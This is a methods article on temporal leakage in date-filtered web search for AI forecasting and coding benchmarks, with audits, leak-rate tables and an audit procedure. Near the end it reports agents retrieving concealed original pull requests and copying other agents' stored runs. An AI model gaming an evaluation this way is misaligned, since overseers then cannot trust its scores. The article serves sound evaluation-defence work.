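A search service can apply the right cutoff and still return later information, because it filters by the date it has assigned to a page, while the system being tested reads the page's current text. The best measurements of how often this happens come from forecasting tests, in which a system predicts an event whose outcome the evaluator already knows. Researchers usually set the cutoff to the day the question opened, to limit the system to what a forecaster could have known then.

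Forecasting questions are well suited to testing a date filter because nobody can publish an outcome before the event. If a page states the outcome, that text must have been written after the cutoff, even if the page has an earlier date. Programming questions rarely allow this inference, because a manual may describe the solution years before anyone asks the question.

### What date-filtered searches let through

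*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used 393 resolved questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. Using Google's "before:" operator, the researchers fetched 38,879 pages, about 100 per question. They repeated the searches with DuckDuckGo's date range and fetched 34,454 pages, with usable results for 389 questions.

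OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then received each page along with the question, the outcome and the cutoff, and scored the page's information from after the cutoff on a scale of 0 to 4. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| Score | Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or nothing relevant to the question | – | – |
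| 1 | On the topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

The judge's instructions illustrate the scale with a question about whether two countries will ratify a treaty by 2024. A report that one country's parliament introduced a ratification bill in 2023 scores 3. An official register scores 4 if it shows that one country ratified the treaty and the other was ineligible.

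About a third of the pages contained something later than the cutoff (33.2% for Google and 34.5% for DuckDuckGo). The shares of questions with leaks are higher partly because each question had about 100 pages that could leak, and a system that opens ten pages will see fewer leaks. In a later experiment, 93 questions with at least one answer page had an average of 2.6 such pages each. Ten pages picked at random from 100 would include at least one of them no more than about a quarter of the time. But a system picks the most promising results, so it would probably find them more often.

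Two people also scored 134 pages by hand. The judge model gave the same score on 76.1% of them, counting 0 and 1 as equal, and most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. For pages that gave the answer, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.82. This is good agreement, but the hand-scored set contained at least 19 pages at each score level, while answer pages are rare in ordinary results. If the judge wrongly gave a 4 to one clean page in 200, then with 100 pages per question, 39% of questions without an answer page would appear to have one. A set of 134 pages is too small to rule out an error rate that low, so the 41% and 55% are less certain than the finding that about a third of pages contained later information.

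El Lahib and colleagues also measured how much the leaked pages helped, using the Brier score. If a system gives an event the probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, then

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and a system that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 93 questions all opened in 2025, after the forecasting model's training data ended.

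| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages scored 0 | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Pages scored 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Pages scored 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages scored 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 |

More than 70 clean pages hardly improved the score compared with having no pages. About five leaked pages lowered it from 0.242 to 0.108, where lower is better. The median score fell from 0.102 to 0.014, so a typical forecast went from about 32 percentage points off to about 12.

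The experiment shows how much leaked pages can help, which is more than they would add in a normal run, because the researchers chose questions known to have an answer page and kept clean pages out of the leaked sets. The model that judged the pages was also given the outcome, so it may have given high scores to some old pages that merely suggested the correct outcome. The same model made the forecasts, and it could have misread a page in the same way both times.

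Older cutoffs generally leaked more. On Google, 46.3% of pages contained later information when the cutoff was in 2021, 46.5% in 2022, 34.5% in 2023 and 26.6% in 2025. The set had no questions from 2024. DuckDuckGo followed the same pattern. El Lahib and colleagues attribute this to pages having had more time to change since the older cutoffs. Stack Overflow questions can be more than ten years old, so a cutoff set just before one of them would give pages far more time to change than any cutoff in this study.

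Other audits have found lower rates, but none found a date filter that worked on its own. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) used Google's filter with a cutoff of July 1, 2026, only months before they published. A language model read each page before the forecasting system did and withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages because they disclosed information from after the cutoff. These figures count a page each time a search returned it. When the same model reviewed 3,087 pages again at a higher effort setting, it reached the same decision on 95.7% of them, so its decisions were consistent, though both reviews could share a mistake.

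Murphy (2026) audited Brave's date filter in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*. A language model classified 341 of 2,272 search results (15.0%) as leaking later information. A different model had already screened the results during the run, removing 320 of those leaks and 577 clean results. About 1.5% of the results that reached the system were leaks, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the system had searched the web. Reporting only the percentage of leaked pages can therefore understate how much of a test is affected.

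A system may ignore a leaked page. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much later information influenced the forecasts. They estimated how far each claim in a model's explanation moved its forecast by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims. On 827 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, later information accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the total influence when the models used date-filtered search. Without search, the share was at most 0.6%, so nearly all of this influence came from the retrieved pages.

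### What carries over to programming questions

A programming evaluation would use the same search services and filters, so the filters would probably fail in the same way, though the rate may differ. Searches about world events return many news pages, where publishers update articles and display newer headlines around them, whereas searches about code return manuals, forum threads and repositories. A single headline can also reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, but a code fix usually depends on particular lines.

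Other differences could make programming questions leak more. An error message is a more specific query than a news topic, so a search for it is more likely to return the page that holds the answer. The cutoffs are also often older. No one appears to have published a similar audit for programming questions, so evaluators have to run their own, which is easier if they know which pages are likely to leak answers.

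### Old pages with new text

The most common problem is probably that a page has changed since its date. For a question about North Korean missile launches with a cutoff in November 2021, Google returned a launch database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023, because its owners had kept updating it. Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, give the example of Yahoo Finance's page of past share prices, which has a fixed address and an old date but a table that grows every trading day. They conclude that a single date cannot describe such a page, and use a language model to check the content instead.

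Stack Overflow threads have the same problem. If the search service dates a thread by its question, a 2014 thread passes a 2018 cutoff with all its answers, including those posted after 2018. The cutoff excludes the test question's own thread, but an older thread about the same error can pass and may now contain the solution.

Answers can also change after they are posted. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) reports that, in data up to June 2022, 36.6% of 2.86 million answers about C, C++ and Android had at least two versions. Across the site, the average code snippet had 1.66 edits, and the 99th percentile was six. Many snippets never change, including 80.6% of the C and C++ snippets in which a code scanner found a security weakness, but an edit can come years after posting. One C/C++ snippet from January 2013 still had its original text in December 2018, and by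 July 2020 someone had fixed two of its three flaws. A system with a 2014 cutoff could read the repaired code because it still carries the 2013 date.

A late edit date doesn't prove that a post's content changed. On June 20, 2020, Stack Overflow automatically edited 338,622 posts when it switched to a new text format. A filter that relies on the latest edit would withhold those posts from any test with an earlier cutoff, even if their advice hadn't changed. An auditor should compare the versions in a post's edit history and read the comments, because a user who spots a mistake often leaves a comment without editing the answer. Jallow and Bugiel found security-related comments on 3.1 million posts, but only 98,139 of those posts also had an edit with a security-related message. Many edits have no message, so the true overlap is larger.

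The README file that introduces a GitHub project describes the current version of the software, even if the project is ten years old. An issue page keeps the date of the original report while users add comments, link the pull request that fixes the bug and close the issue. If the cutoff falls between the report and the fix, a filter that uses the report's date lets the whole page through, including the link to the fix.

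Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that withholding every page that has changed can also distort the score. The earlier version may have contained misleading information that would have hurt the forecast. In programming, that could be a wrong answer that its author later corrected. A programmer at the time would have read the bad advice, but the system never sees it, so it looks better than it should. Using a copy of the page stored before the cutoff avoids this problem because the mistake is still there.

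### New text around an old page

Sometimes the leak is outside an article's main text. For the same missile question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing later than the cutoff, but a box of related articles on the page mentioned a long-range missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.

Stack Overflow shows linked and related questions next to a thread, and their titles can be years newer than the thread. A title may not contain a full solution, but it may name the function or package that the system needs. In the Chroma example, a related question whose title mentioned HuggingFaceEmbeddings would supply the main part of the accepted answer. GitHub issue pages can leak answers in a similar way because they list later issues and code changes that refer to them. Removing these links and their titles before the system reads the page prevents the leak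 and keeps the rest of the page.

### Wrong and missing dates

A page's own date can also be wrong. El Lahib and colleagues retrieved a page that was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result, dated January 14, mentioned the prize. A harness that rechecks the date by reading it from the page will accept the same false date.

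Mirrors make this more likely because they can carry several dates. Suppose a user reports a bug on March 4, the developers publish the fix on May 20, and the evaluator sets the cutoff to May 19. In August, another site copies the issue page, which now includes the fix. The result depends on the date the copy shows:

| Date on the copy | What the filter does |
|---|---|
| March 4, from the original report | Lets the fix through |
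| The August copying date | Withholds the page |
| None | Depends on how the search service treats undated pages |

An undated copy can still get an early date. A service that estimates dates from the text could use the date in an error log that the user pasted into the bug report. The August date is the safest of the three, but only if the site copies the page once. If the site first copied the page in April and refreshes the text every month without changing the date, the copy will pass the filter even though it contains the fix.

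### What a page leaves out

A page can reveal an outcome without mentioning it. In a search on whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, with a cutoff in October 2021, Google returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that none had occurred. El Lahib and colleagues capped such pages at a score of 3 because an omission can mislead.

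In programming, the current manual may no longer list a function, which suggests that the developers removed it. A list of known bugs may no longer include the bug used in the test. These omissions help a system find the cause of an error but seldom supply the code to fix it, so they should matter less than in forecasting. They are hard to catch because nothing on the page is obviously too new.

### Today's ranking of old pages

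Even if every page is as it was on the cutoff date, the search engine still ranks the pages using present-day information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a cutoff before 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, including an article on how the Electoral College works. The date became closely tied to politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology. The top five results of a search for "Yamal" limited to the first half of 2022 included a Barcelona fan forum's discussion of Lamine Yamal, then an unknown 14-year-old footballer.

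The researchers also compared two searches with a cutoff before 2022. "October 7" returned articles about conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" returned general pages about the date and nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815. The examples are persuasive, but the researchers picked them and say they can only hypothesise about the cause. The examples also don't show how often today's ranking helps a system, or by how much.

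An obscure programming blog post from 2016 might describe a method that later became the standard fix for a bug. If thousands of pages now link to it, a search may rank it first, though in 2016 it would have been far down the results. The post is fair evidence, and an auditor who reads it will rightly find nothing later than the cutoff. But the system found it more easily than a programmer could have at the time, and an auditor cannot detect that advantage by reading the results.

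### An audit procedure

The audit should use the searches that the system made during the test, because an auditor's own queries may find different pages. The evaluator picks questions at random and uses the run logs to collect the snippets and pages that the system received for each one after filtering.

The auditor then looks for anything later than the cutoff. A useful rule for dating pages, taken from the prompts in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), is to use the visible publication details or a dated news URL, and to ignore copyright notices, the dates of events in the text and the time a search engine crawled the page. For code, version numbers and syntax give further evidence. For example, an answer dated 2014 that uses Python's f-strings must have changed since, because f-strings were introduced in Python 3.6 in December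 2016.

A page can mention a date after the cutoff without containing information from after the cutoff. In Murphy's audit, the screening model rejected a page about the usual weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, although the page described a typical June rather than that particular one. Similarly, a manual written before the cutoff may announce that a future version will remove a function.

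The auditor should decide whether the text is too new before seeing the answer to the test question, and only then score how much of the answer the text reveals. Wang, Wang and Deng describe a filter that had access to the outcome and withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because it matched the result, even though the forecast was published two days before the announcement. A language model can do the first reading of a large sample, but people should check its decisions as they would check a leak judge's.

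Random sampling may miss rare types of leak, so the evaluator should also test the filter on pages known to contain an answer. Some already exist, such as the original thread, its mirrors and old threads with later answers. The evaluator can make others by inventing a question about a function that does not exist and publishing it with an answer on pages with a correct date, a false early date or no date. The question should be invented because publishing a real test question would create a new leak. The evaluator should first check that each page appears in a search without the filter, because otherwise its absence from the filtered results does not show that the filter removed it.

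In a hypothetical audit, an evaluator randomly picks 40 of a benchmark's 600 Stack Overflow questions and reads five pages that the system opened for each. Of the 200 pages, 26 (13%) contain material from after the cutoff date. Seven pages, opened for five of the questions, give the answer.

Five of the 40 questions checked, or 12.5%, had a leaked answer. The exact 95% confidence interval is 4% to 27%, so about 25 to 160 questions in the full benchmark could be affected. Estimating the rate to within about five percentage points would require checking roughly 170 questions. Reading more pages for the same 40 questions would help much less, because pages found for one question tend to leak together.

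The evaluator also searches for 30 known answer pages with the filter on.

| Type of page | Pages tested | Got through | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New page with the correct date | 10 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| Old thread with a later answer | 10 | 8 | 44% to 97% |
| Copy with no date | 10 | 3 | 7% to 65% |

The filter clearly fails on old threads with later answers. It blocked all the correctly dated new pages, but only ten were tested, so the true failure rate for them could be as high as 31%. The evaluator should not combine the three rows into one rate, because that rate would depend on how many pages of each type they chose to test.

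A published audit should include the leak rate per question and per page, with uncertainty intervals, and the number of leaks that contained the answer. It should also list the search service, the cutoff and the date of the searches. These figures measure only exposure. Estimating how much the leaks raised the score requires rerunning the evaluation with the leaked pages blocked, and five affected questions are probably too few for that.

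## Measuring what the date filter costs

A date filter removes leaked answers, but it also removes legitimate help, such as manuals for newer library versions, migration guides, corrected forum answers and recent issue discussions. If a system scores 62% with open search and 52% with the filter, the ten-point drop could come from losing leaked answers, losing legitimate help, or both.

Losing useful pages to the date filter matters if readers take the score as a guide to how the system performs today, when it can read the whole web, or if the grader runs a library version newer than the cutoff. It doesn't matter if the score is meant to show what the system could have done at the cutoff date.

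### What newer documentation is worth

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, and tested 11 models whose training data should end earlier. In one change, SciPy's `histogram` function was removed in favor of NumPy's. Each model had to write a short example of the new usage. When the models received only a brief description of the change, 42.55% of the examples ran, compared with 66.36% when they also received the full documentation.

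Both rates exclude examples that don't reflect the change at all, about a quarter of those written from the brief description, so the two percentages cover slightly different sets of examples. The researchers also gave the models the right page, which a search might not have found, and most of the models were small and are now old. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes with the same page, but its training still couldn't have covered a change made later.

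*RustEvo^2* (2025) includes the search step. For functions in the Rust language released after a model's training data ended, models succeeded about 35% of the time with no information and 48.4% of the time when a program retrieved documentation. When they received the exact entry for the function, they succeeded 57.7% of the time. Retrieval therefore produced about 60% of the gain that the exact entry produced.

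A cutoff removes this gain only if it falls before the release, so using a separate cutoff for each item usually removes less of the gain than using a single cutoff for the whole benchmark.

A date filter does the most harm to tests built around new releases. *WebCode* (Ahn, Cammany and Sridhar, 2026) describes 33 coding tasks that the search company Exa based on library releases after August 1, 2025. Exa rejected any task that either of two leading models could still solve without search after up to three rounds of making it harder. A cutoff before the release would remove the information these tasks require. Exa sells search and chose tasks that need it, so the tasks don't show how often ordinary programming depends on recent documentation.

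### Corrected answers and newer threads

A cutoff also withholds corrections to old forum answers, although many of those answers never receive one. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched data from August 2017 for comments calling an answer "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date", and found 52,177 such answers. In a sample of 669 answers they manually confirmed as obsolete, people had updated only 20.5%.

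In 58.4% of the 52,177 cases, a user called the answer obsolete within 24 hours of its posting, so it had probably been out of date from the start. A copy of the page saved just before the cutoff will usually contain both the obsolete answer and the warning, unless the answer was posted that same day. These figures don't show what share of all Stack Overflow answers is obsolete, because they cover only answers that someone complained about, and about a quarter of the comments the search found were false alarms.

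Zhang and colleagues also separate answers that no longer work from "legacy" answers, which still work for older software. One commenter called an answer obsolete as of version 3.0.0 of the web framework Rails, but a programmer maintaining an older Rails project could still use it. A system repairing that project needs the old answer, and the updated answer might mislead it.

New threads can also contain information that the manuals lack. In *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge*, Kou and Chen (2026) used a program to write reference pages from Stack Overflow posts, and 34.4% of the knowledge in those pages was missing from the official documentation. Withholding later threads but allowing current manuals would therefore still remove some legitimate help.

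Stack Overflow and its sister sites now produce fewer such threads. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports that questions on the Stack Exchange site for Ethereum, a blockchain platform, fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, while the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. Questions on Stack Overflow have also become harder. According to *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026), basic questions made up about a third of the total before the release of generative AI and 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. Its explanation is that people now take simple problems to AI models. A search can't find the answers in those private conversations, so they can't leak into an evaluation or help the model being tested.

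It is less clear where the public answers have gone. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in the Reddit communities it covers, whereas an earlier estimate put the fall on Stack Overflow at 25%. So these communities kept their own questions, but that isn't evidence that programmers moved there. *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026) examined 25,227 issues from the GitHub repository of the code editor VS Code and found mostly practical problems, such as configuration, reliability and logging in. That fits the idea that issue pages now hold much of the useful discussion, but the study covers only AI features in one project and doesn't compare its issues with Stack Overflow.

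The material a cutoff removes therefore depends on the age of the question. For a question from 2012, the filter removes more than a decade of forum threads, including those from the site's busiest years. For one from 2025, it probably removes mostly manuals, release notes and issue discussions. An evaluator can check this by counting the pages of each type in the harness's record of withheld pages.

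### The date cutoff on question-answering benchmarks

Han and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of scores with and without a date cutoff. They used Perplexity's date filter to limit its three Sonar agents to pages from before each benchmark's release date. They also ran the agents with unrestricted search and with no search. They published the scores only as a chart, so the results below have no exact figures.

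| Benchmark | Date cutoff compared with open search | Date cutoff compared with no search |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Lower, especially for Sonar Deep Research | Well above |
| SimpleQA | Lower | Well above |
| GPQA | About the same | About the same |

Search kept most of its benefit under the date cutoff. Unfiltered search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled it on SimpleQA, and scores with filtered search were still far above those without search. Search made little difference on GPQA under any setting, so the GPQA result doesn't show that a cutoff is harmless on questions where search matters.

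The drop on the other two benchmarks may have causes other than leaked answers. Han and colleagues say that if Perplexity's filter kept all the earlier pages, later pages contributed to accuracy and perhaps to contamination. They assume that nobody needs later knowledge to answer the questions, but even then later pages can help, because a new article may explain an old fact more clearly or be easier to find.

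The loss of helpful pages is a weaker explanation for the drop on Humanity's Last Exam. The benchmark came out in January 2025 and the tests ran in May and June, so a perfect filter would have removed only four or five months of the web. SimpleQA's makers say every question can be answered with knowledge from before the end of 2023, so few of its questions should have depended on what the filter removed. Leaks outside Hugging Face are one likely cause of the drop, since the Hugging Face copies that the agents found explain only about half a point on Humanity's Last Exam.

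The filter could also have caused the drop. If it removed old pages that had a recent update date, the agents lost legitimate material that was available before the benchmark's release. Undated pages could have passed the filter, leaving some leaks in place and making the drop too small. The experiment can't separate these effects. A simple check is to set the cutoff to the day of the test, so that there are no later pages to remove. Any consistent drop would then come from the filter's side effects, although the check wouldn't detect the loss of old pages with recent update dates.

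On the medical benchmarks, detected leaks may account for little of the gain from search. On MedXpertQA, search raised the accuracy of the main agent that Wang and colleagues tested from 28.45% to 40.61%, a gain of 12.2 points. They found leaked answers to only 23 of the 2,450 questions, and the agent answered 17 of those correctly. Even if it would have failed all 17 without the leaks, the leaks added at most 0.7 points. The leak judge may have missed some cases, but five times as many leaks would still explain less than a third of the gain. A date cutoff that removed half of the useful pages on such a benchmark could lower the score by several points while removing hardly any leaks.

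### Search when the project itself is off limits

For programming, the closest measurement comes from *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which blocks the project under repair but leaves the rest of the web open. Its 500 tasks come from 246 GitHub repositories and often require information from outside the project. The researchers ran eight models in OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents, first without search and then with tools for searching the web and opening pages. A blocklist covered the project's pages on GitHub and GitLab, its raw files and its API addresses, and stopped commands that would download the project. The researchers also removed later commits from the supplied history.

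Seven of the eight models scored higher with search, but the average gain was only 1.6 points. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, improved its score from 46.12 to 48.73. Across the 32 comparisons (eight models on four types of task), scores were higher with search in 20, the same in two and lower in ten (31%).

The last column of the table covers a separate experiment, in which GPT-5.4 ran at its highest effort setting in OpenAI's Codex harness. The researchers replaced the default prompt with one that encouraged the model to search while coding.

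| Type of task | Tasks | Average change with search, eight models | Models better / worse | Change for GPT-5.4 with the search prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix that needs information from other projects | 200 | +1.3 | 4 / 3 | +8.9 |
| Fix that needs scientific or engineering knowledge | 72 | +3.4 | 6 / 1 | +19.4 |
| Update for a new version of a library | 178 | +1.3 | 5 / 3 | +4.2 |
| Whole project written from a description | 50 | +0.6 | 5 / 3 | +0.1 |

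GPT-5.4's overall score rose from 48.5 to 56.7 with the new prompt, a much larger gain than any model made in OpenHands. The model could already search under the default prompt, so the gain did not come from turning search on. With the new prompt it searched about 2.8 times as often, though the instructions may also have changed how it worked in other ways. The result suggests that an evaluator who tests a date filter on a system that rarely searches will underestimate how much the filter could hurt the performance of a system that searches often.

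Some of these gains may also come from leaks. The blocklist targets the project's own addresses, but several of the scientific projects, such as Biopython and GeoPandas, are popular libraries that people copy widely. A mirror or a newer package release could have contained the fix. Chen and colleagues set no cutoff date, so their results include help from pages of every age. A date filter would have kept the older pages and so would probably have removed only part of the benefit of search, although it could have removed the helpful pages and left the harmful ones.

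The choice of cutoff date matters for tasks that update a project for a new library version. The test environment has the new version installed, but the code is written for the old one, so the system needs the library's migration guide. The library's developers usually publish that guide with the release, before the project makes its own update. A cutoff just before the project's fix would keep the guide, while one before the library's release would remove it.

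### When newer pages mislead

Newer pages can also lower a score, especially when the code is old. In one BeyondSWE task, the project behave-django used old versions of Django. The agent assumed a much newer version, searched on that basis and rewrote a setup function in the newer style, which broke the project's tests. It could have avoided the mistake by checking which version was installed. A cutoff from the time of the old version would have removed pages that supported the wrong assumption, but it couldn't have prevented the assumption, which the model made before it searched.

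*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) suggests that documentation for the right version helps models a lot with old code. Its 328 problems each require a specific version of a Python library, from releases between 2014 and 2023. The models had probably seen most of these versions in training, so the difficulty was using the right one. When a program retrieved pages from a collection of documentation relevant to the problems, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. A cutoff shortly after each version's release would keep this kind of documentation, if the evaluator has copies from the time.

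Live web search helped much less. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 45.1% of the problems without search and between 44.1% and 46.5% as an agent, depending on which of three search tools it used. GPT-4o fell from 49.1% to between 23.9% and 33.5%. The agents ran in a different harness, which may explain much of GPT-4o's fall, and Misra and colleagues didn't test whether newer pages were the cause. Still, the contrast fits what a programmer would expect, since a search for a function usually returns the current manual.

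Most harmful pages may be harmful for reasons unrelated to their age. In *Search-Induced Issues in Web-Augmented LLM Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python exercises with and without web search. They ran each exercise three times and counted it as solved only if all three programs passed. Search helped OpenAI's search model solve 23 exercises it had failed without search, but made it fail 17 it had solved. The numbers were 48 and 44 for o4-mini, and 15 and 15 for DeepSeek-R1. Across the nine systems, search caused an average of 73 new failures for every 100 new successes.

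Two of the researchers read the 93 pages behind 40 of the new failures and judged 73 of the pages harmful. Of those, 88% contained code for a different problem, and 12% contained wrong code for the right problem. For example, code on one page checked whether two words have the same letters and counted repeated letters, which the exercise did not require. The researchers didn't classify pages by age, and a date filter would remove such pages only by chance. They also didn't read the pages behind the successes, so those runs may have retrieved just as many irrelevant pages without using them.

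The new successes also need checking. The exercises come from a public benchmark, so some of the helpful pages may have contained its solutions. In that case, legitimate pages helped even less than the counts indicate.

A date filter can raise the score on old code by removing manuals for the wrong version. None of these studies tested a date filter on version-specific problems, so the size of that benefit is unknown. The benefit is most likely when the task environment has old libraries and the filter's cutoff date matches them.

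### Separating leakage from lost help

To estimate how much of the drop comes from each cause, an evaluator can run the same questions with and without the filter, then look separately at the questions where a leak judge found an answer. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 programming questions. With open search, the system solves 248 of them (62%), and with the date filter it solves 208 (52%). The leak judge finds answers to 80 of the questions in the open-search logs.

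| Questions | Number | Solved with open search | Solved with the filter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a detected leak | 80 | 64 | 36 | 28 |
| With no detected leak | 320 | 184 | 172 | 12 |
| All | 400 | 248 | 208 | 40 |

If the judge found every leak, the drop of 12 successes among the 320 clean questions (3.75%) must come from the filter removing legitimate help. Assuming the same rate for the other 80 questions, lost help also explains 3 of their 28 lost successes. That makes 15 successes lost this way, or 3.75 points. The remaining 25, or 6.25 points, come from leakage.

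This calculation is sensitive to missed leaks. The judge in the medical tests by Wang and colleagues found 83.3% of the leaks on one benchmark. If the judge here did equally well and raised no false alarms, there were really 96 questions with leaks, and 16 of them are among the 320 that look clean. Let *h* be the share of questions that the system loses for lack of legitimate help, and *g* the extra share that it loses among questions with leaks. Then

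80(*h* + *g*) = 28

320*h* + 16*g* = 12

Solving these gives *h* ≈ 0.02 and *g* ≈ 0.33. Lost help now accounts for about eight questions (2.1 points) and leakage for about 32 (7.9 points). Missing one leak in six made the first estimate of lost help almost twice as large as it should have been.

The assumption that both groups lose help at the same rate is also doubtful, because the questions with leaks may be harder and depend more on recent documentation. Without it, the evaluator can still give a range. If the 80 questions with leaks lost no legitimate help and the judge missed nothing, lost help would account for 12 questions, or 3 points. If all 28 of their lost successes came from lost help, it would account for the filter's whole ten-point drop, although that is hard to believe when the system had access to the answers.

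A third run avoids the comparison between different groups of questions. The harness applies the same date filter, but it sends every page it would withhold to the leak judge and delivers the page if the judge clears it. The judge should use the same standard as in the leak checks. Then

lost help = score with cleared pages − score with the filter

leakage = score with open search − score with cleared pages

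In the invented example, suppose the system solves 222 questions in the third run. Lost help is then 14 questions (3.5 points), and leakage is 26 (6.5 points). The 14 is a net figure and may combine larger gains and losses. For example, the cleared pages might have helped the system solve 24 more questions but made it fail ten that it had solved with the filter. In that case, the evaluator should report both numbers. With those counts, the 95% confidence interval for lost help runs from about 0.7 to 6.3 points. Repeating each run several times would narrow the interval and show how many of the changes are ordinary variation.

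The third run restores old pages that the filter withheld because of a missing or recent date, so its estimate of lost help includes the filter's mistakes. That estimate is too high if the judge clears leaked pages, and too low if it blocks useful manuals. The first method also has the problem of missed leaks, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the judge is reliable. Both methods also assume that the date filter stops all the leaks. If answers get through in new text on old pages, the filtered score is too high, and the evaluator has to remove those pages before making either comparison.

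Lost help can also be negative, meaning that the later pages removed by the filter would have lowered the score. Suppose a system working on old Django projects scores 60% with open search, 58% with the date filter, and 54% when cleared later pages are added back to the filtered search. The later manuals lowered its score by four points, and the leaks raised it by six. An evaluator who looked only at the two-point drop from open to filtered search would underestimate the effect of the leaks by two thirds.

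## Choosing other safeguards and combining them with a cutoff

A date filter lets through some old pages that contain answers and removes some legitimately useful newer ones. Evaluators can reduce both problems by adding other safeguards, and for some tests one of these works better than a cutoff.

### Blocklists

A blocklist removes known sources of the answer and leaves the rest of the web available. It takes few resources to run and, unlike a date filter, it works on pages that have no date.

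*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, runs that benchmark. The test harness replaces the project's history with a single commit before giving the repository to the system, and restores the original history only for scoring. It also blocks five GitHub addresses, including those for raw files and the API. CAIS warns that these fixes may not be comprehensive and that more powerful models may find other ways to game the test. The blocklist covers only GitHub, so the system can still reach mirrors on other sites and newer package releases.

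The restrictions don't seem to have lowered scores much. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in this setup, compared with Anthropic's reported 53.4%. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with a reported 57.7%. These comparisons are rough because the choice of harness affects scores at least as much. GPT-5.4 lost 4.2 points when CAIS moved it from Codex to a plain command line.

An evaluator can test a blocklist with a fixed set of searches. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* describes a test of 40 queries about 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, run through one search service on one day. For 35 queries, the top ten results included a page linked to the task. Seven queries led directly to the answer and another 23 to part of it. Running the same queries with the blocklist on would show which sources it still lacks.

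Blocklists work best when the answers are in a few known places. A blocklist alone is a poor defence for Stack Overflow questions, because scrapers copy the threads widely.

### Runs without web access

Turning off the web blocks access to every online copy, including mirrors nobody has listed. The CodeArts Model Team (2026) uses this policy for the coding tests in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*. The team acknowledges that some bug reports link to images or other pages, which the system then can't open, but considers leaked answers the greater risk. An evaluator could recover some of this context by supplying the linked pages as they stood before the fix.

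The CodeArts team also forbids two commands that display a project's past commits. If an agent's settings can't disable them, the team searches the log afterwards and marks a successful run as failed if either command appears. This is too strict when the repository contains only old commits, which are fair evidence. It would lower the score of the Qwen Team's coding model from about 60% to 48%, although searching the cleaned history gave that model no apparent advantage. The rule also treats agents unequally, because an agent blocked from running a command can carry on with the task, while an agent that runs it fails. Removing the later commits avoids both problems.

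The best evidence for sealing a test comes from *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), which asks agents to update the documentation of open-source projects, usually after a code change. When the researchers audited an earlier version, they found that agents had retrieved the original pull request in 31% of runs, even though the task concealed the project's identity. In another 6%, agents copied from other agents' earlier runs, which were stored on the same machine. Each run now has a fresh container that can contact only the model's provider. A program flags output that resembles the published documentation, and the researchers found no copying when they reviewed the flagged cases.

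The copying between agents would have continued without a web connection, so a sealed harness has to isolate runs from each other as well as from the web.

Sealing a test also removes legitimate help, and GPT-5.4's results on BeyondSWE suggest that the loss is greatest for systems that search frequently. An evaluator can limit the loss by putting manuals for the right library version in the container.

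### Frozen snapshots

A frozen snapshot replaces live search with a stored set of documents. Nothing published later can enter it, and every system searches the same material, so other researchers can repeat the test under the same conditions.

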